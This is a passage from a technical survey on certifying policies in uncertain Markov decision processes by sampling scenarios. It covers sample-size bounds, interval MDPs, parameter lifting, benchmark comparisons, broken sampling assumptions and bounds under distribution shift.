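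Requiring an event with probability exactly 1 causes another difficulty. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether sampled steps can establish that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. Their counterexample has three states. From the start, the system moves to the target with probability p and otherwise to a waiting state. From the waiting state, it moves to the target with probability a at each step and otherwise stays put.

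If a is positive, however small, the system reaches the target with probability 1. If a is zero, it may wait forever. Until somebody observes the system leaving the waiting state, the data are the same in both cases. To certify the policy correctly with probability at least 1 − β, the number of sampled steps must be at least

1 + ln(β/(1 − p)) / ln(1 − a).

For p = 0.5, a = 10^−6 and β = 0.01, this is about 3.9 million steps. Since a is unknown and may be smaller, no sample size that depends only on β and the numbers of states and actions is always enough. Akshay and colleagues prove that this limit also applies to checking a certificate that somebody else proposes.

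The difficulty disappears if the designer knows a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min = 0.01 and a transition has not occurred in 459 tries, the designer can rule it out with 99% confidence. This calculation uses the formula from the second section, applied to one transition instead of one environment.

Akshay and colleagues use p_min to construct a certificate called a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step until the system reaches the target. The expected number of remaining steps is a natural choice, since it falls by exactly one. They compute the certificate on a model learned from samples and prove that it remains valid for the true system if the learned probabilities are accurate enough. The required accuracy can be extreme. If the farthest state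 is ten steps from the target and p_min = 0.1, their condition requires the errors in all the probabilities to add up to less than about 10^−14.

In their tests, the certificates remained valid under much larger errors. They computed a certificate on each of seven small models, then changed the transition probabilities slightly to represent the true system. All seven certificates still held, although the theoretical condition failed in the three models that contained rare transitions. The tests used one chosen change per model instead of errors from actual sampling, so they show that the condition is conservative but not how often a learned certificate would fail.

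A designer who only needs to know whether the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every state doesn't need accurate probability estimates. In a finite MDP under a fixed policy, the system does so exactly when every state has some path to the target, which depends only on which transitions are possible. If p_min is known and the system can be started in any state, the designer can find the possible transitions by sampling from each state often enough. The number of samples needed per state grows only logarithmically with the number of transitions.

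Schnitzer and colleagues assume that this list of possible transitions is known and is the same in every environment. They note that the assumption isn't strictly necessary, but their interval MDPs rely on it. Suppose the specification is to get through a gate at the end of the walkway eventually. On most mornings the gate has some chance of opening at each step, but on a few it is locked. On a locked morning, the gate never opens in any run, but the method still gives the probability of its opening a tiny positive lower limit because the transition is on the list. A gate with any such chance of opening at each step will open eventually, so the worst case computed for the locked morning is as good as if the gate were working.

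More runs can't correct this error. Statistical model checking avoids it because a robot still waiting when the run ends counts as a failure. Adding a time limit to the specification, such as getting through within 1,000 steps, also works. With that limit, the gate in the interval MDP's worst case opens with the tiny probability at the bottom of its interval, so the locked morning correctly fails the check.

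## How rare a failure can sampling certify, and when is it better to check every model?

Most of the certificates so far have an ε of about one per cent or more. If a failure can kill someone, one bad environment in a hundred is far too many. The table applies the basic formula to smaller values of ε at 99% confidence. The third column uses Badings and colleagues' speed on the drone model, 5,000 samples in nine and a half minutes. The last column assumes that the walkway's owner measures one morning per day.

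| Certified violation probability | Models needed, all passing | Time for the drone model | Time on the walkway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 52 seconds | 1.3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 9 minutes | 13 years |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 6 days | 12,600 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 17 years | 12.6 million years |

Accepting 90% confidence instead of 99% only halves these numbers.

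### Why no black-box method does better

If the designer knows nothing about P and can learn about a model only by checking it, N passes justify no stronger claim than the formula gives, as the second section explained. A policy that fails in slightly more than one model in a million may pass every check, and its results are then the same as a perfect policy's.

A better analysis of the data can't help, because the data are identical. Choosing each model based on earlier results doesn't help either, because every earlier result is a pass and the failing models could be anywhere. Even a procedure that denies a certificate to half of all perfect policies only reduces the required sample from 4.6 million models to 3.9 million.

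The classical bounds for convex designs have a similar limit. Lauer points out that no tighter bound holds for every convex problem, because in some the violation probability matches the bound exactly.

### What extra knowledge buys

A designer who knows how quickly the result can change from one model to the next needs far fewer checks. On the walkway, the probability of crossing is (1 − v)^10, which falls by at most 0.01 when v rises by 0.001. A single check at v = 0.005 gives 0.951, which is 0.051 above the requirement, so every v within 0.0051 of that value also passes. That range includes all slip probabilities from 0 to 0.0101, whatever the distribution P. If the owner knows that v never exceeds 0.01, no sampling is necessary.

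Smoothness is much less useful when there are many parameters. If the designer had to check ten values of each parameter, the drone's 900 parameters would require checking 10^900 models.

Requiring a margin in the sampled models can also make a design safer. In an example from Lauer, the design is a point that must stay inside a circle, and each scenario is a random tangent line that the point must not cross. With five tangents, the standard solution is in a corner outside the circle and violates 20% of all tangents. If the point must keep a certain distance from the five lines, every solution is inside the circle and violates no tangents.

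But a margin doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to rule out rare failures. A policy might get the robot across with probability 0.98 in every sampled model and still fail completely in one model in a million. Without smoothness or a similar assumption, the comparison of the two policies still applies. Lauer's bounds reduce only the extra samples needed for searching over many variables.

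Knowledge about P can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose weather records show that storms occur on one day in ten thousand, and the designer has already proved that the drone's policy passes on every calm day. If a simulator can produce storms in their natural proportions, the designer can sample only storms. A policy that passes in all 459 sampled storms fails in at most 1% of storms, with 99% confidence, and therefore on at most one day in a million.

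Importance sampling generalizes this technique. The designer draws models from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each result by the ratio of the model's real probability to its probability under that distribution. This requires knowing the ratios. If storms are ten times as frequent as recorded, the bound in the example is too low by a factor of ten.

### How bad the failures are

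A basic certificate doesn't identify the failing models or limit how badly the policy does in them. Suppose one policy gets the robot across with probability 0.89 on the worst 1% of mornings, while another makes it fall every time on those mornings. Both have a violation probability of 0.01.

If every sampled model passes, lowering the requirement doesn't separate mild failures from serious ones. After 459 passes, the designer can claim that at most 1% of mornings fall short of 0.9, and the best available bound on mornings that fall short of 0.5 is also 1%. If some sampled models fail, their computed probabilities show how serious those failures are, but a rarer and worse kind may still be missing from the sample.

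### Robust and interval MDPs

The alternative is to cover every model in a set. A robust MDP has, for each state and action, a set of possible distributions over next states. Interval MDPs are one example. (An ambiguity set over environments is something else, since it contains distributions over whole models.)

The robust dynamic programming from the previous section can also find a policy, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) describe in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*. In each state, it chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the distributions in the set. This policy does at least as well as the computed value in every model in the set. If the designer is certain of the set, the guarantee involves neither ε nor β.

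The calculation is fast because the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, which also causes the pessimism described in earlier sections.

Similar pessimism can arise within a single step. Suppose two machines fail independently, the first with probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Both fail with probability 0.18 only if the individual probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, and then the first machine fails alone with probability 0.42. If the designer only puts an interval around the probability of each of the four joint outcomes, the opponent can choose 0.18 for both machines failing and 0.14 for the first failing alone, a combination that no allowed pair of failure probabilities produces. Schnitzer and colleagues add constraints that exclude many of these impossible combinations. Their set still contains every real possibility, so the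 guarantee remains valid.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting also lets each state choose its own parameter values, but it then reduces the pessimism step by step. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a region, meaning a range for each parameter.
2. Give each state its own copy of the parameters.
3. Let each copy take only the lowest or highest value in its range. In models where no transition probability contains a power such as v², no value in between can be worse.
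4. Solve the resulting model with an ordinary model checker to get bounds that hold throughout the region.
5. If the bounds don't settle the question, split the region and repeat.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of splitting a parameter range. A chain reaches a bad state only by taking three steps in a row, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q, where p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and q is between 0.6 and 0.7. The highest possible probability of reaching the bad state is 17.5%, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. If p can differ between states, the first step can have probability 0.6 and the second 0.7, which raises the maximum to 29.4%. To prove that the true probability stays below 20%, the method splits the range of p at 0.4. The lower part gives 19.6%, which is below the limit. The upper part gives 25.2% and needs more splits, so the proof takes at least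 six checks.

If the model also contains a choice of actions, the result is a game between the policy and an opponent who sets the parameters. A single policy that wins this game works throughout the region without knowing the parameter values, although splitting the region can produce a different policy for each part.

The number of parameters limits the method more than the number of states. Quatmann and colleagues tried to classify 95% of each parameter space as passing or failing within one hour. They succeeded on a two-parameter model with 45 million states. A 379-state model of a semi-autonomous vehicle took less than a second and 162 regions with two parameters, but about 15 minutes and 621,175 regions with four.

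Heck and colleagues avoid many splits by merging steps that depend on the same parameter. In their example, p and 1 − p become one step with probability p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25, so a single check gives 17.5%. Merging steps lets some benchmarks with up to 100 parameters, previously out of reach, finish in seconds. The limit of "tens of parameters" that Badings and colleagues gave in 2022 is therefore out of date for some models, but the drone's 900 parameters are still far more than 100.

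Their version also removes a restriction that matters for the locked gate in the previous section. The original method requires the same transitions to be possible throughout a region, so no region can contain both locked and working gates. Heck and colleagues allow such regions, as well as parameters that switch between separate designs. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends the technique to systems with random delays and a deadline, under assumptions that keep the worst case at the ends of the ranges.

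### The two approaches on the same benchmarks

Badings and colleagues compared their sampling method with the parameter lifting results of Quatmann and colleagues on nine models. The models describe a protocol that resends lost packets (brp), an anonymity protocol (crowds), unreliable electronic components (nand) and a consensus protocol. Parameter lifting measures the size of the passing and failing regions, so the comparison only makes sense if P is uniform over the parameter space.

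The sampling figures in the table are lower bounds from 25,000 samples at β = 0.0001. The sampling times are the published times per 1,000 samples multiplied by 25, and the lifting times come from the faster of two published runs. Quatmann and colleagues used one processor core and Badings and colleagues had 32, so small differences in time mean little.

| Model | Parameters | Passing: lifting / sampling | Failing: lifting / sampling | Seconds: lifting / sampling |
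|---|---|---|---|---|
| brp (256,5) | 2 | 0.055 / 0.070 | 0.898 / 0.910 | 6 / 32 |
| brp (16,5) | 4 | 0.275 / 0.284 | 0.676 / 0.682 | 1,597 / 9 |
| brp (32,5) | 4 | 0.232 / 0.240 | 0.718 / 0.728 | 2,722 / 9 |
| crowds (10,5) | 2 | 0.537 / 0.547 | 0.413 / 0.417 | 6 / 3 |
| crowds (15,7) | 2 | 0.411 / 0.420 | 0.539 / 0.544 | 518 / 4 |
| nand (10,5) | 2 | 0.218 / 0.236 | 0.733 / 0.733 | 22 / 102 |
| nand (25,5) | 2 | 0.206 / 0.206 | 0.744 / 0.763 | 735 / 3,916 |
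| consensus (2,2) | 2 | 0.280 / 0.290 | 0.669 / 0.676 | under 1 / 11 |
| consensus (4,2) | 4 | 0.063 / 0.072 | 0.888 / 0.908 | 1,866 / 664 |

Sampling gives the higher bound in 17 of the 18 comparisons. It leaves between 2.0% and 3.6% of the parameter space undecided, while lifting leaves about 5%, partly because Quatmann and colleagues deliberately stopped at 95%. The shares from lifting have no statistical error and come with a map of which parameter values pass. Sampling is faster on all three models with four parameters, by a factor of 3 to 300, while lifting is faster on four of the six models with two parameters.

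Badings and colleagues also calculated how confidently sampling could confirm that the lifting shares are true lower bounds. With 1,000 samples, the confidence averaged over ten runs was between 1% and 43%, because the shares were too close to the true values to distinguish with so few samples. With 25,000 samples, the average was above 99.8% in 17 of the 18 cases.

The exception was the failing share of nand (10,5), where the confidence stayed at 97.5%. Badings and colleagues reran parameter lifting with a smaller tolerance, and the best bound they could reach was 0.747, so they found that 0.733 was already tight. Lowering the claimed bound from 0.733 to 0.7327 raises the confidence to 99.99%, and they conclude that confidence is extremely sensitive to the bound.

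That comparison probably exaggerates the sensitivity. The 97.5% is an average over ten samples, but the 99.99% appears to come from a single sample. In that sample the bound at 99.9% confidence was 0.7338, so the confidence at 0.733 was above 99.9%. A few of the ten samples having low confidence by chance would explain the lower average.

Theorem 2 is also looser than necessary here, because the requirement was fixed before sampling. Removing its factor of 25,000 lowers the average β for the nand share from 0.025 to about one in a million.

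### Fitting a function to the whole region

Sampling can also show roughly where a system fails. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (Liu, Turrini and colleagues, 2023) does this with a polynomial fit like the one Chi and colleagues use in the second section. A linear program chooses the coefficients that minimize λ, the largest error at the sampled points. (This λ is an error margin, not the rate of falls in the second section.) As usual, the polynomial is certified, with confidence 1 − β, to be within λ of the true value for all but a fraction ε of parameter values.

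In one of their examples, the true function of two parameters is q²/(q + 2p − 2pq), with p between 0.01 and 0.09 and q between 0.25 and 0.8. From 280 samples at ε = β = 0.05, they get the linear fit −0.035 + 1.063q − 0.718p, with λ = 0.011. The fit plus λ stays below 0.85 everywhere, so with 95% confidence the true value is below 0.85 for at least 95% of parameter values. The fit is highest at p = 0.01 and q = 0.8, where the true value is 0.796. If the designer needed the value to stay below 0.6, this point would be a definite counterexample.

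The guarantee doesn't limit the error in the remaining 5% of parameter values, so the polynomial could miss a narrow peak entirely. Liu and colleagues normally sample uniformly, so ε measures a share of the parameter region. It equals the risk in deployment only if real conditions are also uniformly distributed. They treat parametric Markov chains, which have no choice of actions, and leave MDPs to future work.

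For a simple safety check, they fit a constant, the worst sampled value. Their formula requires 160 samples at ε = β = 0.05, but the basic bound gives the same guarantee with 59.

Their main practical advantage is that they never compute the exact function, which can be enormous. With ten minutes per problem, their linear fit handled 594 of 936 benchmarks, while the model checkers Storm and PRISM found the exact function for 576 and 522. An exact function is more useful than a linear fit, so these counts compare only how many problems each tool can handle.

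### Choosing a method

When even one failing model in a million is too many, the designer should first try to verify every model in the set. An interval MDP is a good first attempt because it takes little computation, and if its pessimistic bound meets the requirement, so does every model in the set. It works best when the uncertainties are independent, as with machines that wear out separately. If the bound doesn't meet the requirement and the same few parameters appear throughout the model, parameter lifting may still succeed. Both methods give guarantees only for models in the set, so the set must contain the real environment.

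Sampling is the better choice for a system like the drone, which has hundreds of related parameters and no known distribution, if the designer can draw independent models and accept a violation probability of perhaps one in a thousand. It also suits cases where some conditions are impossible to handle. A fitted function is useful when there are few parameters and the designer wants to see which values cause failures.

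The designer can combine the approaches by proving that a policy passes throughout some region, then sampling to find out how often the parameters fall outside it. The violation probability is at most the probability of falling outside. Testing whether sampled parameters lie in the region takes almost no time, so this avoids the model checking in the first table. But showing that the parameters leave the region on at most one day in a million still takes 4.6 million draws, unless physical limits keep them inside it.

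## Which assumptions about the sampling can fail?

The sample sizes in the previous section hold for any distribution P, so the literature calls the bounds distribution-free. This only means that the designer doesn't have to know P. The bounds still depend on five assumptions:

1. The scenarios are independent draws.
2. They come from the distribution that will produce the environments in deployment.
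3. The real environments belong to the family of models from which the designer samples.
4. The designer has not used the scenarios to choose or revise the policy, or has corrected for doing so.
5. The specification was fixed in advance, and the check evaluates it correctly.

If any of these assumptions is false, the formula still gives a value for ε, and nothing in the calculation shows that the value is wrong.

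### A thousand scenarios from ten days

Suppose the owner of the walkway measures the floor a hundred times on each of ten days and treats the results as 1,000 independent scenarios. If the damp doesn't change during a day, the hundred scenarios from that day all pass or all fail. With 2% of days wet, there is an 82% chance that all ten days are dry and all 1,000 scenarios pass. The basic formula then gives ε = 0.0046 at 99% confidence, but the true violation probability is 0.02. The method therefore gives a false certificate 82% of the time instead of at most 1%.

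The owner effectively has ten draws, and ten passes give ε = 0.369. The other 990 measurements can't improve this bound unless the owner knows how much the floor varies within a day.

With weaker dependence, the observed failure rate is about as reliable as one from 1,000/(1 + 99ρ) independent scenarios, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two scenarios from the same day. That is 92 scenarios for ρ = 0.1 and 20 for ρ = 0.5.

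When dependence fades with time, the usual fix is to divide the record into blocks. A theorem in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) splits N observations into 2ν blocks of length t and gives a bound that depends on ν instead of N. With 1,000 observations and t = 50, ν is only 10. Part of β must also cover the dependence that remains across a gap of t steps. For β = 0.01 and ν = 10, the theorem gives a bound only if the coefficient that measures this dependence is below about 0.00056.

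A simpler way to deal with correlated samples is to discard some of them. The controller in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* uses its own past prediction errors as scenarios, and successive errors are correlated. It therefore stores only every (M + 1)-th error, where M is the number of steps over which the correlation lasts. In a test with two water tanks, M was 2, so the controller stored every third error.

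However, the controller draws its scenarios at random from this store, and the theorem bounds the risk for another draw from the same store. The draws are independent even if the stored errors are correlated. The theorem would also apply to 1,000 random draws from the owner's ten days, but it would not bound the risk on the eleventh. A bound on the risk from future errors has to use the number of stored errors as its sample size, not the number of draws.

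The designer can test for dependence by comparing scenarios that are close in time. The comparison should use the slip probabilities, because pass/fail results can't be correlated if every scenario passes. No test can find a cycle longer than the record, such as a dry decade. In the drone example of Badings and colleagues, each day's weather gives one model, so collecting 5,000 scenarios from real weather would take more than 13 years, even if the days were independent.

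### A distribution that changes

Suppose one morning in a thousand is wet. The owner measures 459 mornings and finds them all dry, which happens 63% of the time. The certificate, which says that at most 1% of mornings are wet (ε = 0.01), is correct. Then the roof starts to leak, and 5% of mornings are wet, five times the certified bound. The certificate is now wrong, although the sample was not unlucky and the owner made no mistake.

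Later data can reveal drift, but often slowly. If the owner keeps measuring every morning, there is a 21% chance that the first 30 mornings after the leak starts will all be dry. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a similar delay for machine-learning systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the relation between inputs and correct answers shifted by 2.5%, monitoring detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

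A sequential bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the designer can look at the results after every new sample. Under drift, though, it covers only a running average. A year with 0.1% wet mornings followed by a month with 5% averages about 0.5%, still below the certified 1%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which certifies updates to machine-learning models, reports that its sequential bounds missed even the running average in 6.4% of cases under smooth simulated drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the bound on a sliding window of recent data made it looser but, in a paired comparison, reduced the misses from 6.3% to 0.01% under smooth drift and from 15.6% to 6.5% under bursts.

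The owner can also renew the certificate at regular intervals with fresh samples. If the j-th certificate has an error probability of at most β/(j(j + 1)), the total is at most β however many renewals there are. The tenth certificate then needs 926 passing models instead of 459. Renewal does not protect the owner from a change in P between certificates. That protection requires a limit on how fast P can change. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) assumes such a limit and weights each past sample by its age. The next section covers such limits.

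Deployment can also change the environment. Suppose each crossing polishes the floor and raises v by 0.00001. Starting from v = 0.002, the policy stops meeting the specification after about 850 crossings, even on dry mornings. Measurements from before deployment can't show this, because P now depends on the policy and on how often the robot crosses.

One repair is to add the number of past crossings to the state, which makes the wear part of the model. Another is to run a trial with the final policy and draw the scenarios during the trial. The trial has to be as large as the deployment, because one robot may wear the floor differently than a hundred would. If the designer changes the policy afterwards, the trial no longer represents the deployment.

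### An environment outside the family

In the drone model, the wind can push the drone at most one cell past its target. No values of the 900 parameters describe a gust that pushes the drone two cells past it, so such a gust would never appear in the samples, however many were drawn. Badings and colleagues also consider only parameter values that keep the same transitions possible, which excludes cases like the locked gate from the fifth section.

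A model can also omit a state that matters. Suppose the robot can stop safely when it starts to slip, return to the first cell and try once more. The specification requires it to get across within two tries with probability at least 0.95. In the sampled models, each try succeeds independently with a probability between 0.85 and 0.94. The robot therefore gets across within two tries with probability at least 0.9775, so every sampled model passes.

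In reality, the robot slips because of a worn wheel. The wheel is just as worn on the second try, so trying again never helps, and the true probability of success is between 0.85 and 0.94. The violation probability is 0 in the model family but 1 in reality, and sampling more scenarios would not change the result.

Real runs can expose this error. In a hundred crossings, the robot would fail on about ten first tries, and the models predict that about nine of the ten second tries would succeed. If none do, the family is wrong. But this test works only because somebody thought to look at second tries, and data can't show that a family of models includes everything relevant to safety.

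If real runs are available, the designer can avoid much of the problem by estimating the success probability directly from them, as in the fifth section. The designer can also treat the model's errors as scenarios. The controller in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* assumes linear dynamics, but the water tanks it controls are nonlinear. Near the edge of the allowed range, it violated its limits 40 times with recorded errors as scenarios and 397 times without them. The errors depend on the water level, so errors recorded at one level may not be representative at another.

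### The same scenarios for many policies

The third section corrected the bound for a list of candidate policies by dividing β by the number of candidates. For M policies chosen before sampling, all M certificates hold together with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ ln(β/M) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = β = 0.01, this gives 459 models for one policy, 688 for ten, 1,146 for a thousand and 1,833 for a million. The number of models grows slowly with the number of policies, but the correction requires a list of policies that doesn't depend on the sample.

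Designers usually revise a policy after seeing how it failed. If they add a special rule for each failing model, as in the lookup table in the third section, the revised policy passes in every sampled model but may do no better in new ones.

The correction then depends on how much the designer learns from each test. If the designer learns only whether a policy passed or failed, and stops at the first pass, the next policy is the same whichever sample caused the failure, so ten rounds can produce at most ten policies. More detailed feedback allows many more. The table gives the number of models needed for up to ten rounds at ε = β = 0.01.

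| What the designer sees after a failed test | Policies that could arise | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 10 | 688 |
| The number of failing models | about N^9 | about 8,570 |
| Which models failed | 2^N or more | no number is enough |
| Everything, but with fresh models each round | 10 | 688 per round, at most 6,880 in total |

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that a limit on description length, as in the first two rows, keeps results valid when analysts reuse data. It also uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single data item can affect the answers the analyst receives.

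According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), testing k models on the same n items gives errors of order √(log k / n) if the choice of models doesn't depend on the items, and up to √(k/n) if it does. For 100 models and 10,000 items, that is about 0.02 compared with 0.1. Errors are often smaller than this worst case in practice, partly because successive models make many of the same mistakes. The same may hold for small revisions to a policy, but a designer can't rely on it without measuring the similarity.

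The reader of a certificate can't tell from the scenarios how often they have been used, and so needs a record of every policy tested and what the designer learned each time. Without this record, the only remedy is to check the final policy on newly sampled models.

### A specification that changes, or a faulty check

A designer may also want to certify a property that played no part in the design. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows how to do this with the same data. The method adds the number of scenarios that violate the new property to the complexity, then applies the usual bound. In the third section's example with 1,000 scenarios and β = 10^−6, a decision that depends on 6 scenarios has a certified risk of 3.1%. If 5 other scenarios violate a stricter requirement, the complexity is at most 11, so the risk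 of violating it is at most 4.0%.

The theorem assumes the new property is fixed, so a designer who tries several properties and reports the most favorable one should divide β among them.

The bound also counts only the failures that the check detects. If the check misses half of all failing models, 459 passes certify a violation probability of at most 2% instead of 1%. In general, the designer has to divide ε by the share of failures that the check catches. If the check always misses one kind of failure, the certificate does not cover that kind.

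Such errors can come from ordinary numerical methods. Suppose a robot waits in a cell forever and falls with probability 10^−7 at each step, so it will eventually fall with probability 1. A simple solver starts from an estimate of 0 and updates it until the change per round is below 10^−6. The first update gives 10^−7, so the solver stops and returns that value. A solver that computes lower and upper bounds on the answer avoids this error.

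The designer can test a check by running it on models that are known to fail. This shows how well the check detects failures the designer thought of, but not whether the specification omits a kind of harm. People have to review the specification to find such omissions.

### When there is only one real environment

On the walkway, each morning brings a new environment, so the violation probability is the share of mornings on which the policy fails. If the floor is instead indoors and its slip probability never changes, the policy either meets the specification on that floor or it doesn't. The meaning of a 1% violation probability then depends on where P comes from.

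If P describes a population of floors, a company that sells the robot to 1,000 buildings can expect the policy to fail on the floors of up to about ten of them. An individual buyer learns less, because their floor may visibly differ from most others, for example by being next to a swimming pool.

P may instead express somebody's beliefs about the one floor. The violation probability is then the probability that this person should assign to the policy failing there. Sampling saves them from working out the consequences of their beliefs, but it adds no information about the floor, so more samples won't settle a disagreement between two people. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the floor is too slippery for the policy, and another thinks there is a 10% chance. The first will obtain a certificate of ε = 0.01 from 459 samples 63% of the time, and the second almost never.

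The same distinction matters in climate science, where researchers run many models of a single planet. They can't tell from the set of models alone whether it represents the full range of relevant uncertainties. TU Delft's *How to quantify uncertainty?* quotes a 2019 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which warns that how often an outcome occurs across a set of models is not its probability unless experts judge that the set does represent that range.

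With a single environment, the fifth section's advice to sample more environments instead of doing more runs in each no longer applies. Runs on the real floor are more informative than any number of sampled floors. Suppose the owner believes that v is 0.002 with probability 98% and 0.05 with probability 2%. After five safe crossings, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the slippery floor from 2% to 0.17%. The owner should draw new scenarios from these updated beliefs, since a certificate based on the old ones doesn't account for the five crossings. The update assumes that v is one of the two values, so its result would be misleading if v were 0.015.

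*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) takes a similar view of data from one long record. When a randomly drawn process generates the whole record, the sensible goal is to predict that process, not the mixture of all the processes that could have been drawn. A long record from one building can therefore support a certificate for that building, but it counts as a single draw from the population of buildings.

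If nobody can justify a particular P, the designer can still choose a set of plausible environments and verify the policy in all of them with the methods from the previous section. The designer then has to decide which environments to include, but not how likely each one is.

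## What is left of the bound when deployment follows another distribution?

If deployment can follow any distribution, the bound no longer limits the probability of failure. A policy that fails in only one model in a million will fail every time if deployment always produces that model. A certificate carries over to deployment only if something limits how far the deployment distribution, Q, can be from the sampling distribution, P.

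For a fixed policy, the set of failing models is the same under both distributions. The certificate bounds V_P, the probability of that set under P, and the designer now wants a bound on V_Q, its probability under Q. Any limit on the difference between P and Q can be used to convert the first bound into the second. The conversion is arithmetic, so if the limit is correct, the converted bound holds whenever the original does, and the confidence is still 1 − β.

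### Total variation and density ratios

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The policy fails" is one such event, so if the distance is at most ρ,

V_Q ≤ V_P + ρ ≤ ε + ρ.

The certified risk of 0.027 for Schnitzer, Abate and Parker's drone policy becomes 0.127 at ρ = 0.1.

This rule can't be improved. Suppose the policy fails under P with probability exactly ε. Moving probability ρ from models in which it passes to models in which it fails gives a distribution at distance ρ from P with risk ε + ρ. If P never produces a failing model, the probability can move to a failing model outside P's range. More sampling reduces ε but not ρ, so a designer who can only promise ρ = 0.1 can't certify a risk below 0.1.

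Another way to limit the difference between Q and P is to bound their density ratio. If no event is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then V_Q ≤ Mε. With M = 2, the drone's bound of 0.027 becomes 0.054. The same construction shows that this rule is tight when Mε ≤ 1. More sampling does help here. To certify a 1% risk in deployment with M = 10, the designer needs ε = 0.001, which takes 4,603 passing models instead of the 459 needed for ε = 0.01.

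The density ratio is infinite if deployment can produce conditions that the sampling never does, such as the gust that pushes the drone two cells. If such conditions arise on at most one day in a hundred, and the ratio is at most M for everything else, the bound becomes Mε + 0.01.

In Badings and colleagues' drone results, the share of weather conditions that no policy can handle rose from at most 9.4% to at least 16.8% when a northward push became twice as likely. The total variation distance between the two weather distributions must therefore be at least 0.074, and their density ratio must reach at least 1.8.

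### Small changes in every environment

Suppose a simulator makes the floor slightly too dry, so that the simulated slip probability is always 0.002 and the real one is always 0.0021. The two distributions share no values, so their total variation distance is 1 and the rule gives no guarantee, even though the floors are nearly identical.

The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. It requires a distance between models, such as the difference in slip probability. A coupling of P and Q is a way of drawing two models jointly so that the first follows P and the second follows Q. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance between the two models over all couplings. For the simulator, W = 0.0001.

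A small W doesn't by itself limit the risk. The policy of always stepping forward passes if v is at most about 0.0105. If v is always 0.0104 in the sample and always 0.0106 in deployment, W is only 0.0002, but the risk rises from 0 to 1. To bound the risk, the designer also has to know how much of P's probability lies close to failure.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove a rule that uses this information. Choose a margin t, and let p(t) be the P-probability of drawing a model that lies within t of a failing one. Draw a pair from the best coupling, with the first model from P and the second from Q. If the policy fails in the second model, then one of two things must be true:

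- the two models are at most t apart, so the first lies within t of a failing model, which has probability at most p(t);
- the two models are more than t apart. Since the average distance is W, this has probability at most W/t (Markov's inequality).

Therefore V_Q ≤ p(t) + W/t. The second term can't be smaller in general, because if every sampled model is just over t from failure, a shift within W can move a fraction of nearly W/t of them into failure.

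Scenarios can bound p(t) in the usual way if the check is stricter. On the walkway, the owner checks each sampled morning at v + t instead of v. With t = 0.008, a dry morning with v = 0.002 still passes, because the crossing probability at 0.01 is 0.904. If 459 sampled mornings all pass, p(t) is at most 0.01 with 99% confidence. For the simulator with W = 0.0001, the risk on the real floor is then at most 0.01 + W/t = 0.01 + 0.0125 = 0.0225.

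For a larger model, the designer can let every transition probability vary by up to t and compute the worst case of the resulting interval MDP. The distance between two models is then the largest difference in any transition probability. Because interval MDPs are pessimistic, this method can overestimate p(t), but the bound remains valid.

The best rule depends on the kind of shift. The table compares two changes on a walkway where 0.1% of mornings are wet (v = 0.05) and the others are dry (v = 0.002). To show only the effect of the shift, it assumes the owner knows P exactly.

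| Change in deployment | True new risk | Total variation rule | Density ratio rule | Wasserstein rule, t = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of mornings are wet | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.295 |
| v is 0.0001 higher every morning | 0.001 | 1 | no bound | 0.0135 |

The Wasserstein rule does badly in the first row because a few mornings change a great deal, which raises the average distance. But the proof uses the average only to limit how often a pair is more than t apart. If the designer can bound that probability directly, the bound can replace W/t. In the first row the probability is 0.049, which gives the exact answer.

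### Choosing the margin

A larger margin makes W/t smaller and p(t) larger. Suppose the slip probability varies from morning to morning with an exponential distribution of mean 0.002, so the risk under P is 0.005. Let W = 0.0001.

| Margin t | p(t) | W/t | Bound on the risk in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
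| 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.085 |

The true worst case at this distance is 0.042, so the rule is somewhat loose here. The most efficient way to create failures is to move the mornings closest to the threshold just past it, and W = 0.0001 is enough to move about 3.7% of mornings. A shift too small to notice on any one morning can still multiply the risk by eight.

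A bound on the density can replace the margin. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the fact that, if one of two distributions of a single number has a density of at most L, their probabilities of exceeding any threshold differ by at most √(2LW). The designer doesn't have to check nearby models but has to know L, which is a property of P. In the example, L is 500, the density at v = 0, and the allowance for the shift is 0.32. This is much worse than the margin rule because L is the highest density anywhere, while only the density near the threshold matters.

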